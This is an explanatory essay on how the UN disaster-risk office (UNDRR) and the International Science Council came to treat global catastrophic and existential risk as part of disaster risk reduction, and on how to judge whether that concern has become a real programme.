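# Global catastrophic risk in the UN disaster-risk office and the International Science Council

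## What are UNDRR and the International Science Council, and what do they mean by global catastrophic risk?

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that overwhelms governments worldwide. Researchers often set the threshold at the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity, with recovery still possible. Existential risk is the risk of something worse, either human extinction or an irreversible worldwide collapse of society. Most of the early thinking on both came from philosophers and from scientists alarmed by nuclear weapons.

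Since about 2021, two bodies with a rather different background have taken up global catastrophic risk. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) is the UN's focal point for work on floods, earthquakes, storms and other disasters. The International Science Council (ISC) is a worldwide association of scientific organisations. Both now hold that risks on this scale belong to disaster risk reduction, the work of preventing disasters and limiting their harm, but neither can compel governments to act.

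### UNDRR

UNDRR is part of the UN Secretariat. It is based in Geneva and led by a Special Representative of the UN Secretary-General. Rising losses from disasters in the 1980s led the UN General Assembly to declare the 1990s a decade for reducing natural disasters. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 14–18 March 2015* (2015), the Assembly decided in 1999 to continue the work and set up a secretariat for it. That secretariat later became UNDRR.

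*Our work*, UNDRR's account of itself, lists six activities: coordinating UN agencies, supporting talks between states, bringing governments and others together, training officials, giving technical advice, and campaigning. None of these lets the office inspect countries, make binding rules or punish governments that break their commitments. It also depends on the figures governments report to track progress.

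UNDRR can reach governments through their existing disaster planning. More than 130 countries now have a national strategy for disasters, and the office publishes the guide that many officials use to assess national risks. If it wanted governments to plan for a catastrophe, it could change that guidance, put the matter on the agenda of its meetings and offer help, though only to countries that asked for it.

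### The International Science Council

The International Science Council (ISC) is a non-governmental body based in Paris and is legally an ordinary French association. It was created in 2018, when a council for the natural sciences dating from 1931 merged with one for the social sciences that UNESCO had founded in 1952. Its *Statutes and Rules of Procedure* (2025) set out three kinds of voting member: international scientific unions, national academies and research councils, and other organisations made up mainly of working scientists. Public and international bodies that promote science can join as non-voting observers.

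The members meet as a General Assembly (unconnected with the UN's), the ISC's highest authority, which holds an ordinary session every four years. On non-financial matters, the unions hold 40 per cent of the vote, the academies and research councils another 40, and the remaining organisations 20. The Assembly elects a Governing Board of officers and ten ordinary members, who serve in a personal capacity. Many academies and research councils depend on public funding, but governments themselves have no seat, and the ISC's votes do not bind states.

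The ISC's stated mission is to be "the global voice for science". In practice, it assembles experts, commissions reviews and offers non-binding advice to governments. Its partnership with UNDRR makes sense for both because UNDRR has access to governments and the ISC has access to researchers. Together they maintain a reference list of hazards, the Hazard Information Profiles, and in 2023 they published a joint study of global and existential catastrophes.

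### The Sendai Framework

UNDRR's main job is to look after the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction, an agreement that runs until 2030. Delegations from 187 states took part in the conference that adopted it in Sendai, Japan, on 18 March 2015. The Food Security Portal's *Sendai Framework Lays Out Plan to Enhance Global Disaster Management* describes the agreement as voluntary and non-binding.

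The Framework has four priorities: understanding disaster risk, strengthening how governments manage it, investing in resilience, and preparing for disasters so that rebuilding leaves people safer than before. It also has seven targets, and UNDRR publishes an assessment of progress toward each.

| Target | Aim by 2030 | UNDRR's verdict for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Fewer deaths | On track |
| B | Fewer people affected | Not on track |
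| C | Smaller economic losses relative to GDP | Not on track |
| D | Less damage to critical infrastructure | Not on track |
| E | More countries with disaster strategies | On track |
| F | More international cooperation | Some progress |
| G | Wider access to early warning | On track |

Most of the targets specify a "substantial" change without giving a number. Wilkinson (2015) criticized this in *We leave Sendai with a new global deal on disaster risk*. She particularly criticized the target on strategies, because most countries already had plans and the problems were their quality and funding.

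The Sendai Framework's scope is worded broadly enough to cover the death of a tenth of humanity. The scope paragraph, which PreventionWeb's *Sendai Framework at a Glance* reproduces, includes "small-scale and large-scale, frequent and infrequent, sudden and slow-onset disasters". It covers man-made as well as natural causes, and environmental, technological and biological hazards. This was new, as the previous agreement, the Hyogo Framework of 2005, had dealt with man-made hazards only in a footnote, and Japanese civil society groups pushed hard for fuller coverage after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, according to the World Economic Forum's *10 things to know about the Sendai disaster risk reduction deal* (2015).

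Sendai's scope is wide enough to include catastrophes, but the official United Nations terminology, which government experts agreed in 2016, has no term that singles them out. It defines a "large-scale" disaster as one that affects a society and requires national or international assistance, so a bad regional flood would qualify. The definition also presupposes that somebody outside the disaster can help, which may not be true in a global catastrophe. The terminology has an entry for "intensive" risk, meaning the risk of severe but less frequent disasters, but the annotation is mainly about large cities and densely populated areas. There is no entry for global catastrophic, existential or systemic risk.

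### Armed conflict

War is the big exception. An early draft of the Framework named conflict as a driver of risk in its preamble, and OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, welcomed this and asked for more. But the draft coupled conflict with situations of "foreign occupation", which was bound to be contentious. Conflict was one of three issues on which delegates were still deadlocked on the last day, and the final text leaves conflict out altogether. Wilkinson, then a researcher at the Overseas Development Institute in London, thought the omission "clearly more political than technical", given how often disasters and conflicts occur together.

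Experts wrote the terminology in 2016 and explicitly excluded armed conflict, which had previously gone unmentioned. They defined a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause harm, but added in a note that the term "does not include the occurrence or risk of armed conflicts" or other situations of social instability where humanitarian or national law applies. The UN General Assembly (2017) endorsed this wording on 2 February 2017.

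The terminology therefore covers some nuclear disasters but not others. It names nuclear radiation as a technological hazard, so a meltdown at a power station counts, but a nuclear war does not, even though nearly every researcher lists it as a possible global catastrophe. UNDRR and the ISC departed from this in their 2023 study, which treats both international armed conflict and nuclear winter as hazards that could grow into a catastrophe. Governments might still plan for failed harvests after a nuclear war without calling the war a hazard, but anyone at UNDRR who wants to work on the war itself has to go beyond the definition that states approved.

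### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster specialists split risk into three parts. Hazard is what may cause harm, exposure is the people and things in its way, and vulnerability is what makes them susceptible to it. A common shorthand is to treat risk as the product of the three.

Suppose a river floods a plain once every 50 years, 10,000 people live there, and each flood kills 1% of them because their houses are weak and they get no warning. Each flood then kills 100 people, an average of two deaths a year. Without any change to the river, the average would drop to one if half the residents moved uphill, or if warnings and stronger houses halved the share who die.

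The multiplication is a simplification. United Nations terminology describes disaster risk as a "function" of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity, meaning the resources a society has for coping. These factors may also affect one another. For example, a flood that washes out the road to the hospital makes the survivors more vulnerable to the next hazard.

Applied to catastrophes, this way of thinking shifts some attention from extreme hazards to exposure and vulnerability. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review that UNDRR and the ISC commissioned as groundwork for their joint study, traces how researchers came to this view. Early writers on the subject tended to start with a single dramatic event and describe how it could end the world. In 2018, Liu and colleagues used the standard risk equation to argue that an existential risk can come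 from an extreme hazard or from an extreme vulnerability. In 2021, Mani and other colleagues looked for places where volcanoes sit close to busy shipping lanes, undersea cables and other systems that the whole world relies on. They argued that a moderate eruption at one of these "pinch points" could do damage far beyond its region, whereas the usual assumption had been that only a super-eruption could. UNDRR and the ISC call a hazard's capacity to grow in this way, given enough exposure and vulnerability, its "escalation potential".

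### The definitions and the 10 per cent line

*Hazards with Escalation Potential*, the joint study (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), defines global catastrophic risks as events that could cause widespread disaster beyond the collective power of governments and the private sector to control. They could kill at least 10 per cent of the world's population or alter the future course of humanity, but recovery would remain possible. The study defines existential risks as events that could, directly or indirectly, cause human extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. These are working definitions for that paper only, and no meeting of states has agreed to them.

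The 10 per cent figure comes from a 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that funds work on such risks. Stauffer and colleagues call the figure arbitrary but keep it because the field widely uses it as shorthand for the rough scale people have in mind.

With about 8 billion people alive, 10 per cent is 800 million deaths. The study estimates that COVID-19 killed 6 to 20 million people, so the smallest global catastrophe would be 40 to 133 times as deadly. The study itself rounds the pandemic's toll to 0.1 per cent of humanity and concludes that a global catastrophe would be at least 100 times larger, which is right only if COVID-19 killed about 8 million people or fewer.

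Ten per cent of humanity, or 10,000 people per 100,000, is even further from the death rates UNDRR normally reports. By its count, disasters killed an average of 0.79 people per 100,000 a year between 2014 and 2023, down from 1.61 in the decade to 2014. That average, which is used to track progress under the Sendai Framework, cannot really include most of the deaths from COVID-19, the worst disaster of the period, because 6 million deaths spread over ten years would alone come to more than 7 per 100,000 a year.

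Other researchers use different thresholds. An early definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković required 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses, and by that measure COVID-19 may well have been a global catastrophe. In 2022, Kemp and colleagues proposed the loss of at least 25 per cent of the world's population, which today means 2 billion people, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food within a set period of years or decades. They wanted a term for events that have never happened. Sundaram and Mani note that Kemp and colleagues kept the 10 per cent threshold for "global decimation", which people have arguably lived through before.

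Planners have very few precedents from which to estimate how often global catastrophes occur. The influenza of 1918 killed at most 100 million people, or 5.4 per cent of humanity. The Black Death of the 14th century did exceed 10 per cent by most estimates. Sundaram and Mani say it killed more than half of the world's population, though historians more often give a share like that for Europe alone. The only other candidate Sundaram and Mani offer is a prehistoric population crash. Some researchers link it to the eruption of Mount Toba in Indonesia, while others dispute that it happened.

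Other parts of the definition are looser than its death threshold. It sets no period within which the deaths must occur, a criticism that Stauffer and colleagues themselves report. They also cite 4.95 million deaths associated with drug-resistant bacteria in 2019. At that rate, the total would reach 800 million in about 160 years, and it is unclear from the definition whether that would be a global catastrophe or a dreadful but chronic disease burden. The clause about altering the course of humanity follows an "or", so it has no minimum death toll.

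The part of the definition about governments losing control is probably the most useful to a disaster office. Officials can ask which services would fail, for how long, and who would be left to help, without settling whether 800 million or 2 billion people would die. But that part is too broad on its own, since someone could fairly say that COVID-19 was beyond the control of governments in 2020. The percentage, though arbitrary, is needed to limit the category to worse events.

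There is also some minor confusion about whether existential risks are a kind of global catastrophic risk. Sundaram and Mani call them a subset, but then adopt a definition that would make the two separate, since it says global catastrophes are less severe than existential ones and allow recovery. The joint study keeps them separate, which is clearer.

### Systemic risk

Readers of these documents are most likely to confuse global catastrophic risk with systemic risk, which arises from connections between systems, so that one failure causes others. The UN Secretary-General (2019) warned member states in a report that risk had become "progressively more systemic", that one hazard could set off another across sectors and regions, and that dealing with hazards one at a time was no longer good enough.

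A risk can be systemic without being catastrophic, or the reverse, because "systemic" describes how harm spreads and "catastrophic" describes how much harm there is. The financial crisis of 2007–2008 was systemic because it spread from American mortgages through banks to economies on several continents, but it came nowhere near killing a tenth of humanity. A power cut that stops a single city's water pumps and then its hospitals is also systemic, though the harm is local. A large enough asteroid could kill hundreds of millions of people even if the harm didn't spread through supply chains.

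The two overlap a good deal, because very few events could kill 800 million people directly. Most of the routes researchers describe involve disruption to food, trade, energy or health care. Even the usual asteroid scenario centres on what follows the impact, when dust spreads round the globe, blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Arnscheidt and colleagues, whose 2025 framework Sundaram and Mani discuss, argue that most of what contributes to global catastrophic risk is best understood as part of the workings of a single global system. Stauffer and colleagues write that systemic, cascading and extreme risks can become catastrophic when they reach a global scale.

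A study of how port closures delay deliveries of medicine may be excellent work on systemic risk without including any scenario in which governments everywhere lose control. UNDRR has good reasons to do such studies whether or not it is interested in the end of civilisation, so they count as work on global catastrophic risk only where they trace the failures to that scale.

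## How did global catastrophic risk enter their work?

Global catastrophic risk entered the work of UNDRR and the ISC through two groups. By 2019 people in the disaster field had come to think of risk as systemic, and COVID-19 soon became a vivid example. Meanwhile, a small circle of researchers who study human extinction and the collapse of civilisation wanted the UN to take up their subject. The two groups began working together in about 2021. The work also had a precedent in the 1980s, when the ISC's predecessor spent three years studying what a nuclear war would do to the planet.

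### The nuclear war study of the 1980s

The International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), the natural-science body that merged into the ISC in 2018, took up nuclear war in 1982. A few months earlier, the Swedish journal *Ambio* had published a paper by Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggesting that smoke from burning cities and forests could darken the Earth's surface and profoundly change the weather. According to SCOPE's *Foreword* to the finished study, SCOPE, the ICSU committee for environmental problems, met in Ottawa in June and concluded that the risk of nuclear war "overshadows all other hazards to humanity and its habitat". The *Foreword* also reports that in September ICSU's General Assembly passed a resolution urging its board to appoint a special committee to write an "unemotional, nonpolitical, authoritative and readily understandable" account of the effects of nuclear war.

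About 300 scientists from more than 30 countries took part in the project, called SCOPE-ENUWAR ("environmental effects of nuclear war"). They met in New Delhi, Leningrad, Hiroshima, Caracas and elsewhere. National academies hosted most of the workshops, the Royal Society of London funded the project's office, and American foundations such as the Carnegie Corporation paid for much of the travel. The geographer Gilbert White, a member of the steering committee, recalled in the US Army Corps of Engineers interview *Gilbert F. White* that the study took a year to organise because SCOPE would not go ahead without both American and Soviet participation. The committee also agreed from the outset to stay out of public policy.

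Nobody could predict how many weapons a war would involve or where they would fall. Wherever possible, the scientists therefore started from a physical condition, such as a given mass of smoke in the atmosphere or a spell of freezing weather, and worked out its effects, whatever kind of war had caused it.

Their results filled two volumes, Pittock, Harwell and Hutchinson's *Environmental consequences of nuclear war* (1985), one on the atmosphere and one on ecology and farming. The steering committee drew these conclusions:

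- A major nuclear war could drastically reduce light and temperature over large regions within days, and could change rainfall for months or longer.
- The systems that grow and distribute food are "exceedingly vulnerable" to such changes. Even without any change in climate, damage to farming and food distribution would put a large part of the world's population at risk of a drastic loss of food.
- The indirect effects could therefore do more harm worldwide than the explosions, including in countries that took no part in the war.

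The committee declined to estimate a death toll, explaining that the effects could combine in too many ways and that there was no precedent for how societies would cope.

*Modelling the nuclear winter* (2018), a historian's conference abstract, credits the theory of nuclear winter to collaboration between American and Soviet geophysicists. SCOPE's account credits the central idea to Crutzen and Birks, whose paper came out before SCOPE's study began. The study's achievement was to get scientists from both sides of the Cold War to assess the idea together and reach a general but not unanimous consensus.

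The committee wanted an international group to reappraise the findings periodically and report to governments and citizens. A popular summary, *Planet earth in jeopardy*, was published, but later reviews have been sporadic and have come from other bodies. When Ireland and New Zealand proposed a new UN study of nuclear war in 2024, Grego (2024) pointed out in *Why the World Needs a New UN Study* that it would be the UN's first in more than 30 years. In the United States, the National Academies returned to the question with better climate models in a national study, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025).

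Nuclear winter is still among the hazards in the 2023 joint study, and Stauffer and colleagues credit Alan Robock, a climate scientist who has worked on it since the 1980s, as one of their experts. But the ISC returned to global catastrophe through its work on disasters, and the nuclear war study is better seen as a precedent for that work than as its cause.

### Systemic risk and the pandemic

Every few years UNDRR publishes a Global Assessment Report, its main survey of disaster risk. In the 2019 edition Mami Mizutori, then head of the office, wrote that "risk really is systemic" and that people had never faced such an array of familiar and unfamiliar risks. The Secretary-General told member states much the same thing that year.

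In 2019, UNDRR and the ISC also invited the Integrated Research on Disaster Risk programme to lead work on a new global research agenda. The programme already needed a new science plan, but by the end of September its leaders had settled on something much broader. This was before COVID-19 was known, so the pandemic cannot have started the turn to systemic risk.

The pandemic made the case much easier to explain, because it had closed borders, schools and factories across the world and the damage had plainly spread far beyond health. In a look back at 2021, UNDRR said its work that year had largely concerned how risks connect and set off cascading effects. The ISC joined the research network Future Earth in a 2021 survey of how scientists see global risks, which repeated one first run in 2019.

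Work on systemic risk makes global catastrophe easier to raise as a subject, because anyone who accepts that failures spread may wonder how far they can spread. Such work does not have to cover global catastrophe, however.

### The 2021 Framework for Global Science

The ISC, UNDRR and IRDR published the research agenda in November 2021 as *A Framework for Global Science in Support of Risk-informed Sustainable Development*. A core group of about 20 people guided it, a group of 45 reviewed it, and a survey on the draft drew 57 responses. It sets out nine priorities for researchers and their funders. Its editors stress that they do not mean it as a prescription.

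The titles of the nine priorities refer to complex risks, inequality, governance, new thinking on hazards, technology, regional science, fair transitions, measurement and collaboration. None mentions existential or global catastrophic risk. Existential risk gets one paragraph under the first priority, where the editors write that the fields of systemic and existential risk are new and "are reshaping DRR" (disaster risk reduction). They admit that researchers disagree about terms, methods of assessment and suitable forms of governance, but call this "a key area" for research, including on institutions and funding. They return to the subject under the eighth priority, measurement, and note that uncertainty about such risks is "often very large".

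Two further mentions appear in an appendix. One entry reads "Defining, identifying, assessing and managing existential risks", and another is a question about what governance arrangements might suit them. The editors say the appendix acknowledges individual suggestions from the consultation, many of which they had at least partly worked into the nine priorities.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, gave a more generous reading. It announced that the ISC and UNDRR had made those two items priorities for an agenda that would shape the future of the Sendai Framework. The appendix is headed "indicative research priorities", but CSER's announcement would lead a reader to expect existential risk among the nine main priorities. CSER also reported that the editors had cited one of its papers as an example of best practice. The endnote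 cites the paper only "as an example", in a passage about training in networking and negotiation.

The editors use the word "existential" rather loosely. In their summary they write that today's risks "seem existential" because they threaten many communities and livelihoods and, ultimately, humanity's existence, so the word covers local losses as well as extinction. They also caution that everyday risks are the main concern for many people, and that global risk matters to the extent that it drives those local problems. Many philosophers who write about extinction would disagree, because they think the main loss would be all the people who never get to live. The disaster researchers adopted the term without the ethical views often associated with it.

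The ISC-UNDRR-IRDR editors relied heavily on CSER for their discussion of existential risk. They name the centre as their example of the new field and point readers to its journal special issue, its evidence to a House of Lords committee and its work on public understanding of risk. They also list the Future of Humanity Institute, then at Oxford, and the Future of Life Institute among the networks that could help carry out the agenda. Clarissa Rios Rojas of CSER was one of the 45 reviewers. The editors' broader account of pressures on the planet draws on other sources, including environmental scientists, the UN Development Programme and the World Economic Forum.

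### *Our Common Agenda*

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had used similar language two months earlier in *Our Common Agenda*, his September 2021 report on the future of international cooperation. In a passage that UNDRR later quoted, he wrote that "extreme, global catastrophic or even existential risks" existed in several connected areas. He blamed new technology, climate change and the rise in diseases that pass from animals to people, and called for work to define and identify the risks better.

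He also proposed ways of dealing with them, including a Global Risk Report every five years and an Emergency Platform for "complex global crises", according to *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*. Neither idea was specific to disaster agencies, but a UN official who wanted to work on extinction could now cite the head of the organisation in support.

*Update on the Simon Institute*, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance's 2022 review of its first year, says that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and staff from CSER and the Future of Life Institute helped introduce the concept of existential risk into *Our Common Agenda* through personal contacts in the Secretary-General's office. The institute wrote the review for a sympathetic audience while asking for about 4 million dollars, so it had good reason to present the UN as open to influence. Still,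 it gave the credit to other people, and the terms in Guterres's passage closely match the ones those researchers use. The claim is probably right, though it does not show how much of the passage they shaped.

The Framework for Global Science came out after *Our Common Agenda* but was probably not a response to it. Its editors had taken a nearly final draft to a conference in June 2021, three months before Guterres published his report. CSER had links to both documents, which may explain their resemblance better than any influence of one on the other.

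### The 2022 Global Assessment Report and Cernev's paper

UNDRR published its next Global Assessment Report, *GAR 2022*, in May 2022, again starting from systemic risk. In it, Mizutori, Berryman and colleagues (2022) asked how governance could evolve to deal with future systemic risks, and warned that societies were creating risk faster than they were reducing it.

Alongside the main report, UNDRR published background studies by outside researchers. One was *Global catastrophic risk and planetary boundaries* (2022) by Thomas Cernev, a researcher at CSER. It combined the centre's subject, global catastrophic risk, with an idea from environmental science, the nine "planetary boundaries". These are limits on things like climate change, freshwater use and damage to the ozone layer. The scientists who proposed them say humanity can operate safely within them.

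Cernev imagined four futures that differ in whether humanity has crossed the boundaries and whether global catastrophes are likely. He then judged which of the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals and the seven Sendai targets could be achieved in each.

| Scenario | Planetary boundaries | Global catastrophes | Development goals achievable | Sendai targets achievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Earth | Largely respected | Unlikely | 17 of 17 | 7 of 7 |
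| Earth Under Uncertainty | Largely respected, or position unclear | Highly likely or under way | 9 of 17 | 3 of 7 |
| Earth Under Threat | Extensively crossed | Unlikely for now | 6 of 17 | 3 of 7 |
| Global Collapse | Extensively crossed | Highly likely or under way | None | None |

The goals and targets missing from these counts are ones he rated as uncertain or out of reach.

His main argument is that the two middle scenarios are unstable. Crossing one boundary tends to push the world across others, and the resulting shortages, migration and conflict make a pandemic or a nuclear war more likely. A catastrophe can then stall or reverse development. Cernev concluded that without ambitious policies adopted almost everywhere, the world "continually tends towards the Global Collapse scenario". In that scenario, countries barely cooperate and "total societal collapse is a possibility".

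This is a thought experiment more than a forecast. Cernev gave no probabilities or dates, and he based the ratings on his own judgement, not a model. The drift towards collapse follows from feedback loops that he described but did not measure. There are also signs of haste, as the diagram of the four scenarios contradicts his text by showing the boundaries largely uncrossed under Global Collapse.

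He also took his threshold for a global catastrophe from Bostrom and Ćirković, whose older definition is much less demanding than the one UNDRR and the ISC used a year later. By the World Health Organization's estimate of deaths, COVID-19 passed that threshold, yet most institutions survived. This helps explain why he thought economic growth and strong institutions were achievable even in a world where catastrophes are likely or already happening.

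The threshold was Cernev's own choice in a paper that UNDRR published, but some readers took it to be official. *The future of global catastrophic risk events from climate change* (2022), an article reposted by OA-ICC, a centre that tracks research on ocean acidification, calls it "the United Nations's definition".

His recommendations were more relevant to UNDRR's daily work. He wanted the post-2030 development goals to include one on planetary boundaries, with a target for each of the nine. He also wanted those goals, and the targets and data collection of the next Sendai agreement, to include global catastrophic risk. He put prevention first because it costs less than recovery, but said governments would also need a plan for responding to any kind of global catastrophe. His list of possible catastrophes included nuclear war, artificial intelligence and engineered biology as well as asteroids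 and volcanoes.

The paper soon set off a small controversy. In late May, Byline Times' *UN Warns of ‘Total Societal Collapse’ Due to Breaching of Planetary Boundaries* (2022) asked whether someone had watered down the main report before publication. The British news outlet acknowledged that the report warned that "systems are at risk of collapse" and discussed the danger at several points. But the report did not develop the scenario of global collapse at length, and referred readers to Cernev's paper for that.

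The difference in emphasis does not show that anyone softened the report. A main report usually has room for only a small part of its background studies, and UNDRR posted Cernev's paper on its own website with the full collapse scenario, which it is unlikely to have done if it wanted to bury the conclusion. UNDRR may have preferred to leave the starkest language to an outside author, which is a milder and more plausible criticism. Only the report's earlier drafts could settle the matter.

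Cernev returned to the theme in *Global sustainability targets*, published in November 2022. By then CSER and the Simon Institute were working with UNDRR more directly.

### How the two institutes became partners

CSER dates from 2011 and had an established reputation by the time it approached the UN. Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer set up the much smaller Simon Institute in Geneva in 2021 to connect researchers concerned with the long-term future to UN officials and diplomats. It raised about 144,000 Swiss francs in its first year, and only Seifert worked there full time.

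According to the Simon Institute, the partnership grew out of a workshop. Rios Rojas wanted to build what she called a science-policy interface, a standing group of researchers and officials interested in global catastrophic risk, and asked the institute to help design the meetings. About 30 people attended a two-day online workshop, roughly half of them researchers and half people who worked on risk in international organisations. The institute reported that UNDRR and the ISC said after the workshop that they wanted to understand global catastrophic risks better.

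The institute attributed this interest to the workshop, but some of it very likely existed beforehand. UNDRR and the ISC had overseen a research agenda that called existential risk a key area, and the consultations on it finished in mid-2021. Rios Rojas had helped to review that agenda too. The institute described its estimates of its own influence as "at best, educated guesses".

The institute openly acknowledged that it had to adapt its message. Talk of extinction put off officials who preferred to think about progress, and others asked why they should worry about unlikely events when so much was already going wrong. Each part of the UN also described problems in its own terms, such as security, development or human rights. The institute decided to talk about the governance of risk in general, partly to avoid seeming partisan, and to use COVID-19 as a reminder that things could easily be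 worse. This suited UNDRR, which already worked on pandemics and industrial accidents and could take up the subject without changing its vocabulary much.

The two institutes made their case publicly in May 2022 at the Global Platform, a UNDRR international conference that about 3,000 people attended in person. On 25 May, Rios Rojas invited participants to join her expert group, according to CSER's *Clarissa Rios Rojas presented at the UN Global Platform* (2022). In a separate plenary on widening disaster work beyond natural hazards, she introduced herself as a researcher from Peru and acknowledged that the global south had other problems at the time (Rios Rojas, *Statement from Clarissa Rios Rojas on behalf of CSER*, 2022). Stauffer made two statements about emerging technologies. The Simon Institute reports that a few months later it delivered a study of existential risk and technology that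 UNDRR had requested for the midterm review of the Sendai Framework.

The four organisations then produced the 2023 joint study, with CSER writing the background review and Stauffer as the study's lead author.

### Inside or outside?

UNDRR says that the international community increasingly wanted to understand large-scale risks, and that the four bodies joined forces "in response to this growing demand". But some of the demand came from the people who then helped to meet it. UNDRR illustrates the demand with the passage from *Our Common Agenda*, which CSER's staff had reportedly helped to inspire, and CSER and the Simon Institute had been asking for such work at UNDRR's own conference. The pandemic had surely made officials more receptive too.

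UNDRR and the ISC also played an active part. They had chosen a broad research agenda in 2019, before the Simon Institute existed, and they commissioned work from outsiders they could have ignored. Jenty Kirsch-Wood of UNDRR and Anne-Sophie Stevance of the ISC both belonged to the eight-person group that led the Framework for Global Science. Kirsch-Wood later co-wrote the joint study, and Sundaram and Mani thank both officials for supporting CSER's review. Their involvement over several years suggests real, though perhaps narrow, interest within the two organisations.

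The disaster field developed its own concern with systemic risk, but most of what turned this into a concern with global catastrophe came from outside. CSER and its allies supplied the concepts, much of the research and several of the authors. Some of the money also came from outside. Stauffer and colleagues record that the Simon Institute paid for the literature review and survey behind a study that carries the names of UNDRR and the ISC.

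UN agencies get many of their ideas from researchers, so outside origins are not a weakness in themselves. The nuclear war study also began with a journal article, but in 1982 ICSU's General Assembly, which represented scientific unions and academies from East and West, voted for the study, and scientists from those bodies carried it out. The work that began around 2021 depended much more on a few officials and two institutes, one of which was still unsure how it would pay its staff.

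## What would show that a declared concern has become a programme?

A declared concern has become a programme when there is continuing work with a mandate, a responsible unit, money and reported results. UN bodies express many concerns, but only some get an office, a budget or a deadline. A speech or a study may be the start of a programme, but many lead to no further work.

### Seven steps

Seven steps lead from a first statement to a change in what governments do. Each step usually produces documents, so an outsider can check whether it was taken.

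| Step | What has to happen | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | A leader or governing body says publicly that the problem matters | A speech, foreword or declaration |
| Output | The organisation produces a report, event or tool | The report or tool itself, or a record of the event |
| Mandate | Member states, or others with authority, ask for the work | A resolution, or a work programme that a governing body approved |
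| Responsible unit | A named office has the job | An organisation chart or terms of reference |
| Money | Someone commits funds for more than a single report | A budget line, grant agreement or set of accounts |
| Reported indicator | The organisation publishes the same measure of progress regularly | A series of progress reports using one definition |
| Change in practice | Governments or others do something they did not do before | National plans, laws, budgets or records of decisions |

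An organisation can make a statement or publish a report cheaply and on its own. A mandate requires the agreement of somebody with authority over the organisation, and funding requires somebody willing to pay, so mandates and funding are better evidence of commitment. Change in practice is a separate matter, because a real programme can fail.

Most of the steps have a weak form that is easily mistaken for the strong one. The UN General Assembly often "notes" or "welcomes" a piece of work, which permits officials to act but doesn't instruct them to. The person named on a web page may have many other duties. A grant for one report pays only for that report, and a count of workshops measures only how busy an office is. National law can provide a much firmer mandate. Sundaram and Mani explain that an act passed by the United States in 2022 requires national disaster planning to take account of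 global catastrophic risks.

The steps need not come in order. A donor may pay for a trial before any government has asked for it, and a useful system may run for years without money from the UN. Failing to find a document also doesn't prove that none exists, since few offices publish staff lists and many grant agreements stay private. In such cases, "not shown" is a fairer verdict than "no".

### Who deserves the credit?

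Governments may change their practice for reasons that have nothing to do with the organisation that asked them to. Three further questions help to determine whether the organisation influenced the change.

An organisation that joins a trend already under way deserves credit only for what it added. Nobody can observe what would have happened without its programme, but evaluators can often compare the pace of change before and after the programme began, or check whether the countries involved had already planned the work.

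One test is who paid for the work. An organisation that spends its own core money on a subject has given up something else. If a foundation or a single government pays, the interest may belong mainly to the funder and may end with the grant. Outside funding does not make the work less valuable, but it is weaker evidence of the organisation's own commitment.

Work that survives a change of leadership has probably become part of the organisation's routine. Many projects in large organisations depend on one or two enthusiasts and fade when those people move to another post.

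### Why organisations adopt words without changing what they do

*Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, is the classic explanation of why an organization's formal structure can differ from its daily work. Schools, hospitals and government agencies need to look legitimate to the people who fund and license them, so they adopt the plans, offices and vocabulary that those people regard as proper, whether or not these help with the work. Sometimes they get in the way, so managers keep the formal structure separate from the daily work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Under this arrangement, people assume good faith and avoid inspecting the results too closely.

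This can happen without anyone lying. A disaster office whose donors and partners have begun to talk about existential risk has an honest reason to talk about it too, and may even set up a small unit. On Meyer and Rowan's account, that unit could also be mostly for show, so having one is not enough to pass the test. The last two steps matter so much because a decoupled organisation tends to avoid measuring results, or to measure them in a way that cannot embarrass it.

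Nils Brunsson, a Swedish organisation theorist, argued in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989) that talk can replace action, because a body that has announced its concern comes under less pressure to act. In his account, public bodies answer to groups that want incompatible things, and they can satisfy some with talk, others with decisions and others with action. He did not think this hypocrisy was always bad, since it can let an organisation survive demands it could never reconcile. If he is right, a strong statement of concern is poor evidence that action will follow.

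Carol Weiss, who studied how officials use research, gives the best reason not to dismiss reports. In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), she pointed out that officials seldom act directly on a study's recommendations. More often, ideas reach them slowly through colleagues, consultants and the press, and change what they regard as a problem, a process she called "enlightenment". An official influenced this way may not remember the study, and its effect will not appear in any budget.

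Weiss did not think this was always benign. Poor research can spread as easily as good research, and she described officials who commission a study to put off a decision. Her argument also makes a report harder to judge, because the report's defenders can always say that it is working slowly. They should be able to say what visible effect it would eventually have, such as a new question in national risk assessments or a phrase in an agreed text, and roughly when.

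Someone who has read only Weiss may count every report as a result. Sundaram and Mani's review was groundwork for the 2023 joint study but did not appear until May 2025, so it could be mistaken for a sign of new interest. Counting the review and the study as separate advances would count the same work twice.

Someone who has read only Meyer, Rowan and Brunsson may miss real work that goes by another name. Sundaram and Mani searched the Scopus database for academic documents up to 2024 and found 455 for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk". They warn that very few institutions use either term explicitly, and that much of the research appears outside academic journals. The search also picks up irrelevant papers, such as those on "existential risks" to a particular industry. Similarly, a UN committee on outer space deals with one of the oldest worries about human extinction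 but rarely uses the word.

Evidence of a programme should come from what people do, regardless of what they call it. The activities that count need a firm limit, because otherwise every flood barrier would count as work on global catastrophic risk.

### Asteroids

The UN's work on asteroids went through nearly all the steps, but slowly. According to the B612 Foundation's *Astronauts and cosmonauts call for global cooperation on asteroid threat* (2013), the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space had by then discussed the matter for 12 years. In 2008, an association of astronauts gave the UN a report proposing a warning network, a group to plan missions to deflect an asteroid, and an international body to oversee any such mission.

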